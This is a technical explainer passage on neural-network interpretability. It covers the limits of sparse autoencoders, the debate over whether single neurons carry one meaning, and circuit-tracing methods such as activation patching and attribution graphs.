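The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active entries, so the SAE has to describe each activation with only a few of them. The penalty includes the length ‖d_i‖ because otherwise the SAE could reduce it by making f_i small and d_i long. The two terms conflict, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. For example, if the activation is exactly v1 and the dictionary contains v1, the loss is lowest when f_1 is 1 − λ/2, so the reconstruction comes out too small. Many newer SAEs use a different rule for sparsity, such as TopK, which keeps only the k largest values.

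A transcoder is built like an SAE and is also trained to use few entries, but it predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input. Its entries therefore describe what the layer computes, while an SAE's entries describe what one activation contains.

Training produces directions without labels, so a person or a language model reads the texts on which an entry is most active and writes a short description. Another language model can check the description by using it to predict where the entry will be active in new text. These steps cover only what activates the entry. To test its effect, researchers fix the entry at zero or at a high value while the network runs and observe whether the output changes as they would expect from the label. Researchers often call the entries themselves "features", but they still need to establish whether an entry matches something the network uses.

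### From a one-layer model to a production model

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries and found many entries with clear meanings, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. It was uncertain then whether the method would work on a large model.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The researchers trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token. One entry in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers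 fixed this entry's activation at ten times its maximum value, the model described itself as the bridge.

A more abstract entry responded to errors in computer code. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, it was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Raising its activation made the model predict an error message for correct code. Lowering it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the fault. These interventions are stronger evidence than the labels alone, since the researchers chose the labels by looking only at what activated the entries. Most entries in the smallest dictionary also did not closely match any single neuron. For 82 per cent of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the entry above 0.3.

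Others have since tested whether SAEs separate concepts better than neurons do. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, listed the 80 most active neurons and the 80 most active SAE entries for each of four parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. About 38 per cent of the neurons appeared on all four lists, compared with about 18 per cent of the SAE entries. They also tried to remove one concept from two models while leaving other concepts intact. Two methods that weaken activations selectively worked better on SAE entries than on neurons, one in 38 of 40 comparisons and the other in all 40. Setting activations to zero worked better on SAE entries in only 19 of 40.

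Companies now apply this kind of research to much larger models. Before training a model further on a dataset, the interpretability company Goodfire looks for unintended concepts that become active as the model reads the data, and traces them to particular examples. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that Goodfire has done this with models as large as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Goodfire has also worked with the Japanese company Rakuten to deploy SAE-based detectors of personal information.

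### What the dictionaries leave out

The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 per cent may have been missing. Making the dictionary larger was an inefficient way to fix this, because about 65 per cent of the entries in the largest one were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

Coverage of particular concepts was also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found entries for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own entry depended largely on how often it occurred in the training data. *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live entries. A combination of other entries can still identify a concept that has no entry of its own.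 For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City, but a reader who searches for a New York City entry will find none.

Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. The dictionary of 1 million entries had one for San Francisco, the dictionary of 4 million had two, and the largest had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. It is harmless if the dictionaries are seen as maps at different scales, but it complicates any attempt to list the features a network really has, because the list depends on the size of the dictionary. The list also depends on the random seed used to start training.

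A related problem, feature absorption, makes labels unreliable. Suppose a network represents "city in California" and "San Francisco" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present whenever the text mentions San Francisco. An SAE with one entry for each direction incurs a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry that points halfway between the two can rebuild the same activation with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a San Francisco entry that also contains "city in California", while the general entry stays inactive. Because the general entry still looks like a detector of Californian cities, someone who relies on its label won't know that it misses San Francisco.

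This fault comes from the sparsity term, so a different loss may reduce it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that Matryoshka SAEs, which change the loss to encourage a hierarchy of general and specific entries, have made substantial progress on absorption. But they doubt that researchers can resolve all the faults of SAEs, and they question whether a set of "true concepts" exists for an SAE to find.

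### High scores on random networks

Since nobody has a list of a real network's features, researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these scores on untrained networks. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on both the original and the random models. For each SAE, a language model described 100 entries, then used each description to judge whether the highlighted words in a text activated the entry.

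In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were very similar. A control that gave each token a fresh random representation every time it appeared scored near chance. A high score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the network learned.

Heap and colleagues point out that the SAEs may still be describing the random networks correctly. A random network preserves much of the structure of its input, so an entry that is active on one particular word can have an accurate label. In trained networks, entries in later layers were less tied to single words, as one would expect of more abstract features, but in random networks they were not. The usual scores distinguished trained from random networks to some extent in smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model. The result is therefore stronger evidence against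 the average score than against SAEs.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, so they had the list of true directions that real activations lack. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one found only 3. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others between 7 and 9 per cent. All four still explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found the true directions.

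They also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some parts of the SAEs fixed at random values or close to them. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing particular facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. The comparison is a little less damning than it sounds because, in one version, each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That lets it turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. Even so, researchers would not have detected the handicap from the scores they usually report.

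### Comparisons with simpler tools

Another way to judge SAEs is to test whether they beat other methods at a task. In 2025, Smith and colleagues tried to detect whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B had a harmful purpose. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a small classifier that learns a single direction in the activations from labelled examples. The training data included some jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. The hardest test used different datasets and jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to do well on this test because a probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE entries should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

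The linear probe did better instead. Even in the hardest test, it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The best single SAE entry could not even fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 entries could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when it received the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

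The comparison was not entirely fair to SAEs. The team learned from the SAE entries that only the harmless examples contained questions, and it removed this and other accidental differences before training the probes. Otherwise the linear probe might have learned them. A linear probe also needs labelled examples of a concept, so it cannot reveal a problem that nobody has thought of, as SAEs sometimes can. But this advantage may be small, because other researchers found similar flaws by running a linear probe over general pretraining text and reading the passages it responded to most strongly.

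Further tests have mostly given similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) lists some earlier successes, such as finding and removing bias in classifiers, but notes that each came from a detailed study of a single example. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that SAE probes do not consistently beat simpler methods even under difficult conditions, and that newer SAEs with better reconstruction are no better for probing.

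*AxBench* (2025) compared methods of steering, which means changing a model's internal values to bring a chosen concept into its output. Simple baselines outperformed SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply that the benchmark underestimated SAEs. When they used labelled data to choose the dictionary entries and write their descriptions, SAEs came close to the reference method, LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute. This suggests that the dictionary already contained useful directions but the usual labels did not identify them well. It is only a partial defence, because the main attraction of SAEs is that they need no labelled data.

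These results measure how useful SAEs are, which is only loosely linked to how faithfully they describe the network. The network may not represent "harmful purpose" as a single feature. In that case, even a perfect SAE would have no entry for it, but a probe could still find a direction that combines many features. Smith and colleagues list this as one possible explanation. Another is that their SAEs failed to learn the concept, and they cannot distinguish between the two with their data.

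### Features that are not single directions

*Projecting Assumptions*, by Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, shows with artificial data that each type of SAE is built on an assumption about how a network arranges its concepts, and fails to recover concepts arranged differently. The basic assumption is that each feature is one direction and that distance along it measures the feature's strength.

Some features don't fit this. Language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and Goodfire (2026) found a module in Llama 3.1 8B that does addition with circular representations of numbers. Features that form a curve or a surface are called manifolds. The three directions v1, v2 and v3 can also describe a circle. The sum v1 + v2 lies at 60 degrees, halfway between v1 and v2. This activation is a case of interference if the directions stand for three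 separate features, but a valid value, such as a time of day, if they are coordinates for a circle. The directions alone don't determine which description is right.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, which is based on *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), describes three ways an SAE can represent a curved feature. It can use a separate entry for every point, or a few shared entries that serve as coordinates. In real networks it usually does something in between, using partly overlapping entries that each cover a region. In one model, an entry for cold weather covered one end of a temperature curve and an entry for extreme heat covered the other. Both labels are accurate, but they don't show that the entries cover parts of the same curve. Dividing curves this way may explain part of feature splitting, since a larger dictionary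 can cut the same curve into smaller pieces.

The shape also matters for interventions. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Friday is only about a fifth of the way out from the centre, and no day lies at that point. Balsam thinks this is why strong steering along straight lines so often produces gibberish. Goodfire gets cleaner changes by following the curve.

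Such features can still be explained. Goodfire groups entries that tend to be active in related ways and recovers the whole curve from the group. It has also developed block-sparse featurizers, which keep the sparsity of an SAE but give each entry several numbers instead of one. Balsam sees the new picture as a generalisation of the old one, because a linear probe can still read these features. Explanations do become longer, because the label "day of the week" is no longer enough and a reader also needs to know the shape and how the network moves along it.

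### Does superposition limit explanation?

In general, it is impossible to recover many features from fewer numbers, because different combinations of features can give the same activation. It often becomes possible if only a few features are present at a time. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is still NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Bricken and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because the network has to use its own features and cannot solve hard problems between one layer and the next. Any feature that affects the output must therefore be readable by something about as simple as a layer of neurons, and the encoder of an SAE is roughly such a layer.

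A similar argument applies to information that superposition destroys. When all three features in the plane are present, the activation is zero and no method can recover them from it. But the later layers can't recover them either, so an explanation of what those layers do doesn't need to mention them.

The experiments also suggest that the obstacle is practical. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, TopK found nearly all of 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, so superposition by itself did not prevent recovery. TopK recovered fewer features when many of them were rare, and finding rare features takes more data and larger dictionaries. This could take an enormous amount of work, since a dictionary with a billion entries would need a billion labels, though machines can write them.

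Interference is harder to remove. A dictionary of clean features describes an idealized network that training only approximates, while the real network also responds to small overlaps between feature directions. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies a similar effect in the weights. An explanation that omits the overlaps is simpler but will sometimes predict the wrong output. One that includes them can be exact, but it must describe how each feature interferes with the others, and 10 million features form about 50 trillion pairs.

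## Whether individual neurons already carry one meaning

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed too confusing to interpret. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the confusion came mostly from weak tools and faulty architectures, and that most neurons have one main meaning. He had helped establish the view he now rejects by co-writing the 2020 paper that presented the best-known polysemantic neuron. He also started OpenAI's 2023 project to label neurons automatically.

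In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's four-step argument. First, networks learn almost entirely by grouping related things together, so nothing stops researchers from studying neurons directly. Second, with modern models and tools, this works much better than most people expect. Third, each neuron that researchers understand narrows down what the others can be doing, so the work gets easier. Fourth, studying neurons this way might be most of what interpretability needs, though Cammarata calls this step highly speculative. If the first step is right, superposition is not the obstacle it seemed to be, and researchers can explain a network without first training a second one.

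### The neuron for cats and cars

The neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. In 2020 Cammarata, Chris Olah and their colleagues thought it responded to an arbitrary mixture of things. When Cammarata looked at the same images again, he decided within seconds that the neuron detects V shapes. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have this outline. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

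"V shape" is a better label for the neuron than "cats and cars" because it predicts more, such as the neuron's response to a pool table. In a revision of 30 October, HeadTopics reports, Cammarata clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. The new label may still be incomplete. If a cat's face activates the neuron more strongly than a flame of the same shape, then "V shape" explains why cats and cars share a neuron but does not fully predict the neuron's activation.

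Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's point with an imaginary neuron that is active on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. The five look unrelated but all come from Italy. An inventive reader can find something in common between almost any five things, so the label "Italian products" is credible only if it also predicts new cases, for example that the neuron is active on Italian shoes and inactive on Japanese sports cars.

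### Recursive generalization

Cammarata thinks most apparently polysemantic neurons come from a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that has learned one pattern extends to related patterns, and then to patterns related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step made sense, but someone who sees only the finished neuron finds no visible connection between the inputs it detects.

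Under superposition, features can share neurons because they rarely occur together, whether or not they are related. Many groupings would then work equally well, so the one that training produces would be largely arbitrary and should mostly change if the network is trained again from a different random start. If a neuron instead grew by recursive generalization, the retrained network should again group related things, and saved copies of the original network from earlier in training should contain the intermediate steps.

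Cammarata reports finding the branching pattern everywhere he has watched neurons grow. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least readable neurons he could find, they were spreading into adjacent territory. He also rejects the 2020 circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. He and Olah had assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from this combination. He now says that nothing in the network does so, and he knows of no other published circuit like it.

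These findings weaken a famous argument for superposition, but they don't establish that neurons group only related things. Bricken and colleagues' four-feature example showed that training can favour a neuron that responds to unrelated features even without superposition.

The best evidence on image models comes from retraining. Cammarata changed InceptionV1's architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, but kept its size and training data the same. He had found almost no readable neurons in the original network's last layer, but judged 99 to 100 per cent of those in the new network's last layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused single neurons to mix unrelated things, the small versions should have shown this mixing. Instead, their neurons became coarser, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger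 network had several specific ones. This is good evidence against superposition as the cause of InceptionV1's unreadable neurons. It is weaker evidence about language models, which handle far more concepts than an image classifier.

Making a network larger may not make all of its neurons more readable, either. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) examined "Rosetta" neurons, which have a close match in another model, separately from the rest. As image models grew, the share of neurons with a single meaning rose among Rosetta neurons but fell among the others. Language models showed the same trend.

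### What the audits counted

| Network | Units judged | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | neurons | automated measure of interpretability | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | random sample of 500 neurons | one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles | one main job, often with related offshoots | about 90% |
| Retrained InceptionV1, 2026 | neurons in the last layer | easy to interpret | 99–100% |

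In the audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, a further 7 per cent or so of the poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. The term "pole" comes from the way neurons work in most recent language models. The activation is the product of two quantities, each calculated from the input x:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that stays close to 0 for very negative numbers. Since u · x can have either sign, the activation can be strongly positive at one pole or strongly negative at the other. The neuron then multiplies the activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the residual stream, so the two poles push the stream in opposite directions. In an audit of poles, each is judged separately. A neuron that detects legal terms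 at one pole and birds at the other would count as two poles with one meaning each.

The figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent are not comparable, as Mowshowitz also warns. The 2023 project scored how well a model could predict each neuron's activations from a machine-written description, while the 2026 audits estimated how many meanings each neuron has. A neuron can easily have one clear meaning and still score poorly on prediction. Suppose its activation is exactly 10 on the 1 per cent of tokens that concern the Titanic, and varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 on all others. Its strong activations all occur on tokens about the Titanic, so anyone who looks at them will find one clear meaning. But a description that predicts 10 on every Titanic token and 0 elsewhere explains only half of the variance, because the difference between the two groups of tokens and the fluctuations around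 0 each contribute 0.99.

The comparison within GPT-2 XL is more informative because the network is the same in both years. For a random sample of 500 neurons, the margin of error around 70 per cent is about 4 points, so chance cannot explain the rise. Better tools and a different criterion both contributed, but we can't tell from the two percentages alone how much each did.

Cammarata discusses the choice of threshold in a footnote. Neurons tend to respond weakly to subjects related to their main one. A neuron for Donald Trump is weakly active on MAGA hats and people connected with him, and one for the Titanic on other voyages and steam engines. When he considered only strong activations in the small samples he examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He regards any single score as a rough guide, and says he restored one only because early reviewers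 felt lost without it.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata thinks that when people call a neuron polysemantic, this often reflects the limits of their own understanding more than the neuron itself. He describes a neuron that was active on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text, which looked like an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them. Such cases are a good reason not to give up early, but they also make it hard to refute the claim that a neuron has one meaning, because anyone who fails to find that meaning can suppose that a cleverer reader will find it later. Counting a neuron's jobs cannot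 settle this disagreement, so researchers need descriptions that make checkable predictions.

### Labels written by machines

Automated labels have improved much since 2023. That year, a rater scored neurons in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, and the median score was 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On automated measures, these were about as good as a human expert's descriptions, and a model with only 8 billion parameters could write them cheaply.

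Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November 2026. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of the experts for each token. The paper traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the network use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Some neurons were genuinely polysemantic, so the paper's claim is more modest than the essay's title.

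AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested whether other models could use it. A judge model given the description could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom comes close to a neuron's subject. Also, if a neuron is active in only one passage in a thousand, a judge that errs on 5 per cent of passages of either kind will flag about 50 passages wrongly for each one it flags correctly.

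Tigges and colleagues ran a harder test. They switched a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and replaced its activations with values that a model had simulated from the neuron's description. When the neuron was strongly active, the simulated values repaired 73 per cent of the damage that any such replacement could repair. Agents could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are much better evidence for a description than a rater's opinion.

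The successes concern strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues define as those in the top or bottom 3 per cent of a neuron's range of values. They focus on these because setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations within the experts to zero on every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Weak activations evidently carry little information on average, but an average can hide large errors on rare kinds of text, and those may be the cases that someone checking a model for dangerous behaviour most wants to understand.

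### What a neuron adds

Labels based on what activates a neuron can miss its effect on the rest of the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have almost nothing in common, but on both the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". The neuron's automated description covers only what activates it and doesn't include the name.

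In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's general conclusion, and the work was done outside Goodfire, through Anthropic's fellowship programme. But the criterion is different again. The John neuron counts as having one meaning here, but it might count as polysemantic for someone who reads only its inputs. Nanda's complaint about loose definitions therefore applies to the whole debate, because whether a neuron has "one meaning" depends on whether one looks at its causes or its effects, and on how weak an activation one still counts.

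Individual neurons are already useful for some purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons selected by their descriptions and effects generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had also fallen short of trained probes. Neurons have the advantage of requiring no extra training.

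### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

Reactions to the essay were mixed. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. According to a post that Mowshowitz quotes, some interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought it was merely fine. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The companion paper appeared after Potts made this criticism, and its measurements answer his first objection, that the essay is little more than a hunch.

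The second half is more serious. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. That figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be right, because labelling each part doesn't explain how the parts work together. For example, someone might know what the first two neurons of the lender's network respond to, but not how the network combines them. They might then guess that having both a house and a guarantor counts for more than having one, when it counts the same.

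On safety, Nanda doubts that researchers can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, even if they can make sense of part of it. Hindustan Times gives the deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks, though neither label would warn anyone of this. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, and says he is not announcing a full solution. He hopes that the meanings of neighbouring neurons constrain one another, as crossing words do in a crossword. That could make the whole network easier to understand than an isolated concept such as deception, but nobody has yet understood a whole large language model this way.

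A single prediction also involves many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the companion paper's limit of a 2.9 per cent rise in loss to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In each of the four families of models that are not mixture-of-experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a perfect one-line label, the full list for one token would be longer than most books.

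Explaining a particular answer rarely requires all of a model's neurons, and circuit researchers try to find the few that matter. In Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When 18 related neurons are removed, it answers "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" falls to 0.24, compared with 0.91 when 18 random neurons from the same layers are removed. The experiment shows that the group matters to the answer, but it doesn't show that its neurons hold the information their labels suggest.

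Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, demonstrated the difference in a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, which had to choose between two capital cities. Setting 12 neurons with a strong effect to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries also did almost nothing. Their values were nearly the same on every question, so they carried no detectable information about the particular capital, although the model needed them for some general purpose. In a second experiment, on riddles like the one about *The Lion King*, the selected neurons did respond to the content. Comparing against random neurons is therefore not enough to confirm a neuron's label, and researchers should also swap in activations from other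 inputs.

### A test over the whole range

A decisive test of Cammarata's claim would fix each neuron's description in advance and use it to predict the neuron's activations on new text, including weak ones. Some of the text should be near misses, such as passages about other shipwrecks for the Titanic neuron. The test should also be repeated on a network with random weights, because the usual scores for SAE labels were nearly as high on random networks as on trained ones. The descriptions should be limited in length, because a list of every kind of text that ever activated a neuron might predict well without showing that the neuron has one meaning.

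If short descriptions predicted the full range of activations on the trained network but failed on the random one, Nanda's objection about loose criteria would be much weaker. If they predicted only the extreme activations, that would support the narrower claim by Tigges and colleagues that neurons have a few describable functions when strongly active. On 28 November inneratom-ai announced that its next project would be a labelling study of the 90 per cent estimate.

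The choice of text could still affect the result. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) writes that the field began partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, including ones outside the training data. A neuron's description might hold for billions of tokens of ordinary text but fail on an unusual prompt that triggers such behaviour. Testing on more text can make this less likely, but no finite sample can rule it out without some knowledge of how the neuron computes its activation.

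## Tracing circuits inside a network

A neuron's label describes what activates it, but not how the network computes the activation or what later layers do with it. Circuit research tries to explain both by finding the parts and connections that carry out a computation. Researchers look for them by changing values inside the network and measuring how the output changes.

### Copying a value from one run to another

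The basic technique is activation patching. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy an internal value from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If the output moves towards the second run's output, the copied value carried some of the information that distinguishes the two inputs.

In the lender's network, let c be the neuron that counts how many of x2 and x3 are on, and b the neuron that is active only when both are, so that h = c − b. The applicant (1, 1, 0) has an income and a house and gets the loan. The applicant (1, 0, 0) has only an income and doesn't. In the first run c is 1 and b is 0, and in the second both are 0. Copying c from the second run into the first changes the output from 1 to 0, but copying b changes nothing. For this pair, the circuit runs from x2 through c to the output neuron, and b plays no part. Other pairs give different results:

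| Original input | Second input | Output before patching | After copying c | After copying b | After copying both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, both applicants get the loan, and copying both neurons leaves the output unchanged. Copying either one alone changes it, because the changes in c and b normally cancel. The network never outputs 2 for a real applicant. Patching produces that output by combining c = 2 with b = 0, two ordinary values that never otherwise occur together.

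The choice of inputs therefore affects which circuit researchers find. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that the second input largely defines the task. One of their tasks uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". If the second input replaces a name with a random one, the circuit explains why the model prefers Mary to a random name, which is not quite the same as explaining how it produces "Mary".

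Large models have too many parts to patch one at a time, so programs usually estimate the effect of patching each part. Attribution patching multiplies the difference in a part's value between the two runs by the gradient of the output. This estimate can be wrong when the output doesn't change in proportion to the part's value. For the inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), c falls by 2 and the gradient is 1, so the estimated fall in the output is 2. The actual fall is 1, because the output of ReLU can't go below 0. Some versions average the gradient between the two values, as Integrated Gradients does.

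### Testing circuits against known answers

To test a circuit, researchers patch everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Mueller and colleagues use the ratio

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(full) − m(empty)]

where m is the difference between the model's scores for the two competing answers, and "empty" means that every part has been patched. If f is 1, the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model.

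A higher f is not necessarily better. For the lender's network, let m be the output itself. On the pair (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), a circuit that contains c but not b outputs 2, so f is 2. The circuit's output is higher than the full network's because it leaves out b, which lowers the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two scores, each calculated over circuits of many sizes. One increases with f, and the other measures how far f is from 1. The second is better for explaining the whole algorithm, including the parts that work against the answer.

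Circuit finding does very well by this measure on the sentences about Mary and John. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on the benchmark. For Llama 3.1 8B, randomly chosen circuits had a distance of 0.74 on these sentences, while circuits found by the best methods had a distance of 0.01. On a set of difficult school science questions, the best method had a distance of 0.18. Three teams submitted new methods. Combining several scoring methods or discarding connections with inconsistent effects often improved the results.

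These scores show that a circuit reproduces the model's outputs, but not that it contains the right connections. Checking the connections requires a network whose circuit is already known, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real transformers. It describes how the developers of the InterpBench benchmark get around this by writing a small program, compiling it into the weights of a transformer, and then training another transformer to carry out the same computation with more natural-looking weights.

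Mueller and colleagues built a model of this kind for the task with names. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a connection inside the true circuit above one outside it. In the competition's results, random ranking scored 0.44 and five established methods scored between 0.71 and 0.81. The lowest-scoring of the five had a distance of only 0.03 on GPT-2, while one that scored 0.78 had a much worse distance of 0.29. One artificial model is weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that a circuit can match the outputs almost perfectly without being the circuit that produces them. Arad and colleagues give no known-circuit scores for the new methods, so those methods may be better only at matching outputs.

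### Attribution graphs

The circuits in these benchmarks usually consist of large parts, such as whole layers of neurons, that each do many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that Anthropic uses to build circuits from smaller, more readable parts. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind one output on one prompt.

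The method begins by training a cross-layer transcoder. Like an ordinary transcoder, it predicts the outputs of the neuron layers using only a few active entries at a time, but each entry can contribute to all later layers. Replacing the neurons with these predictions gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer research model and a transcoder with 10 million entries, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in half of the tests. The tests excluded tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

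A replacement that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it for the prompt they are studying. At every layer and token, they add an error term, the difference between the real output and the transcoder's prediction. They also keep the attention patterns, which determine where information moves between tokens, at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The error terms have no readable meaning, so whatever they contribute remains unexplained.

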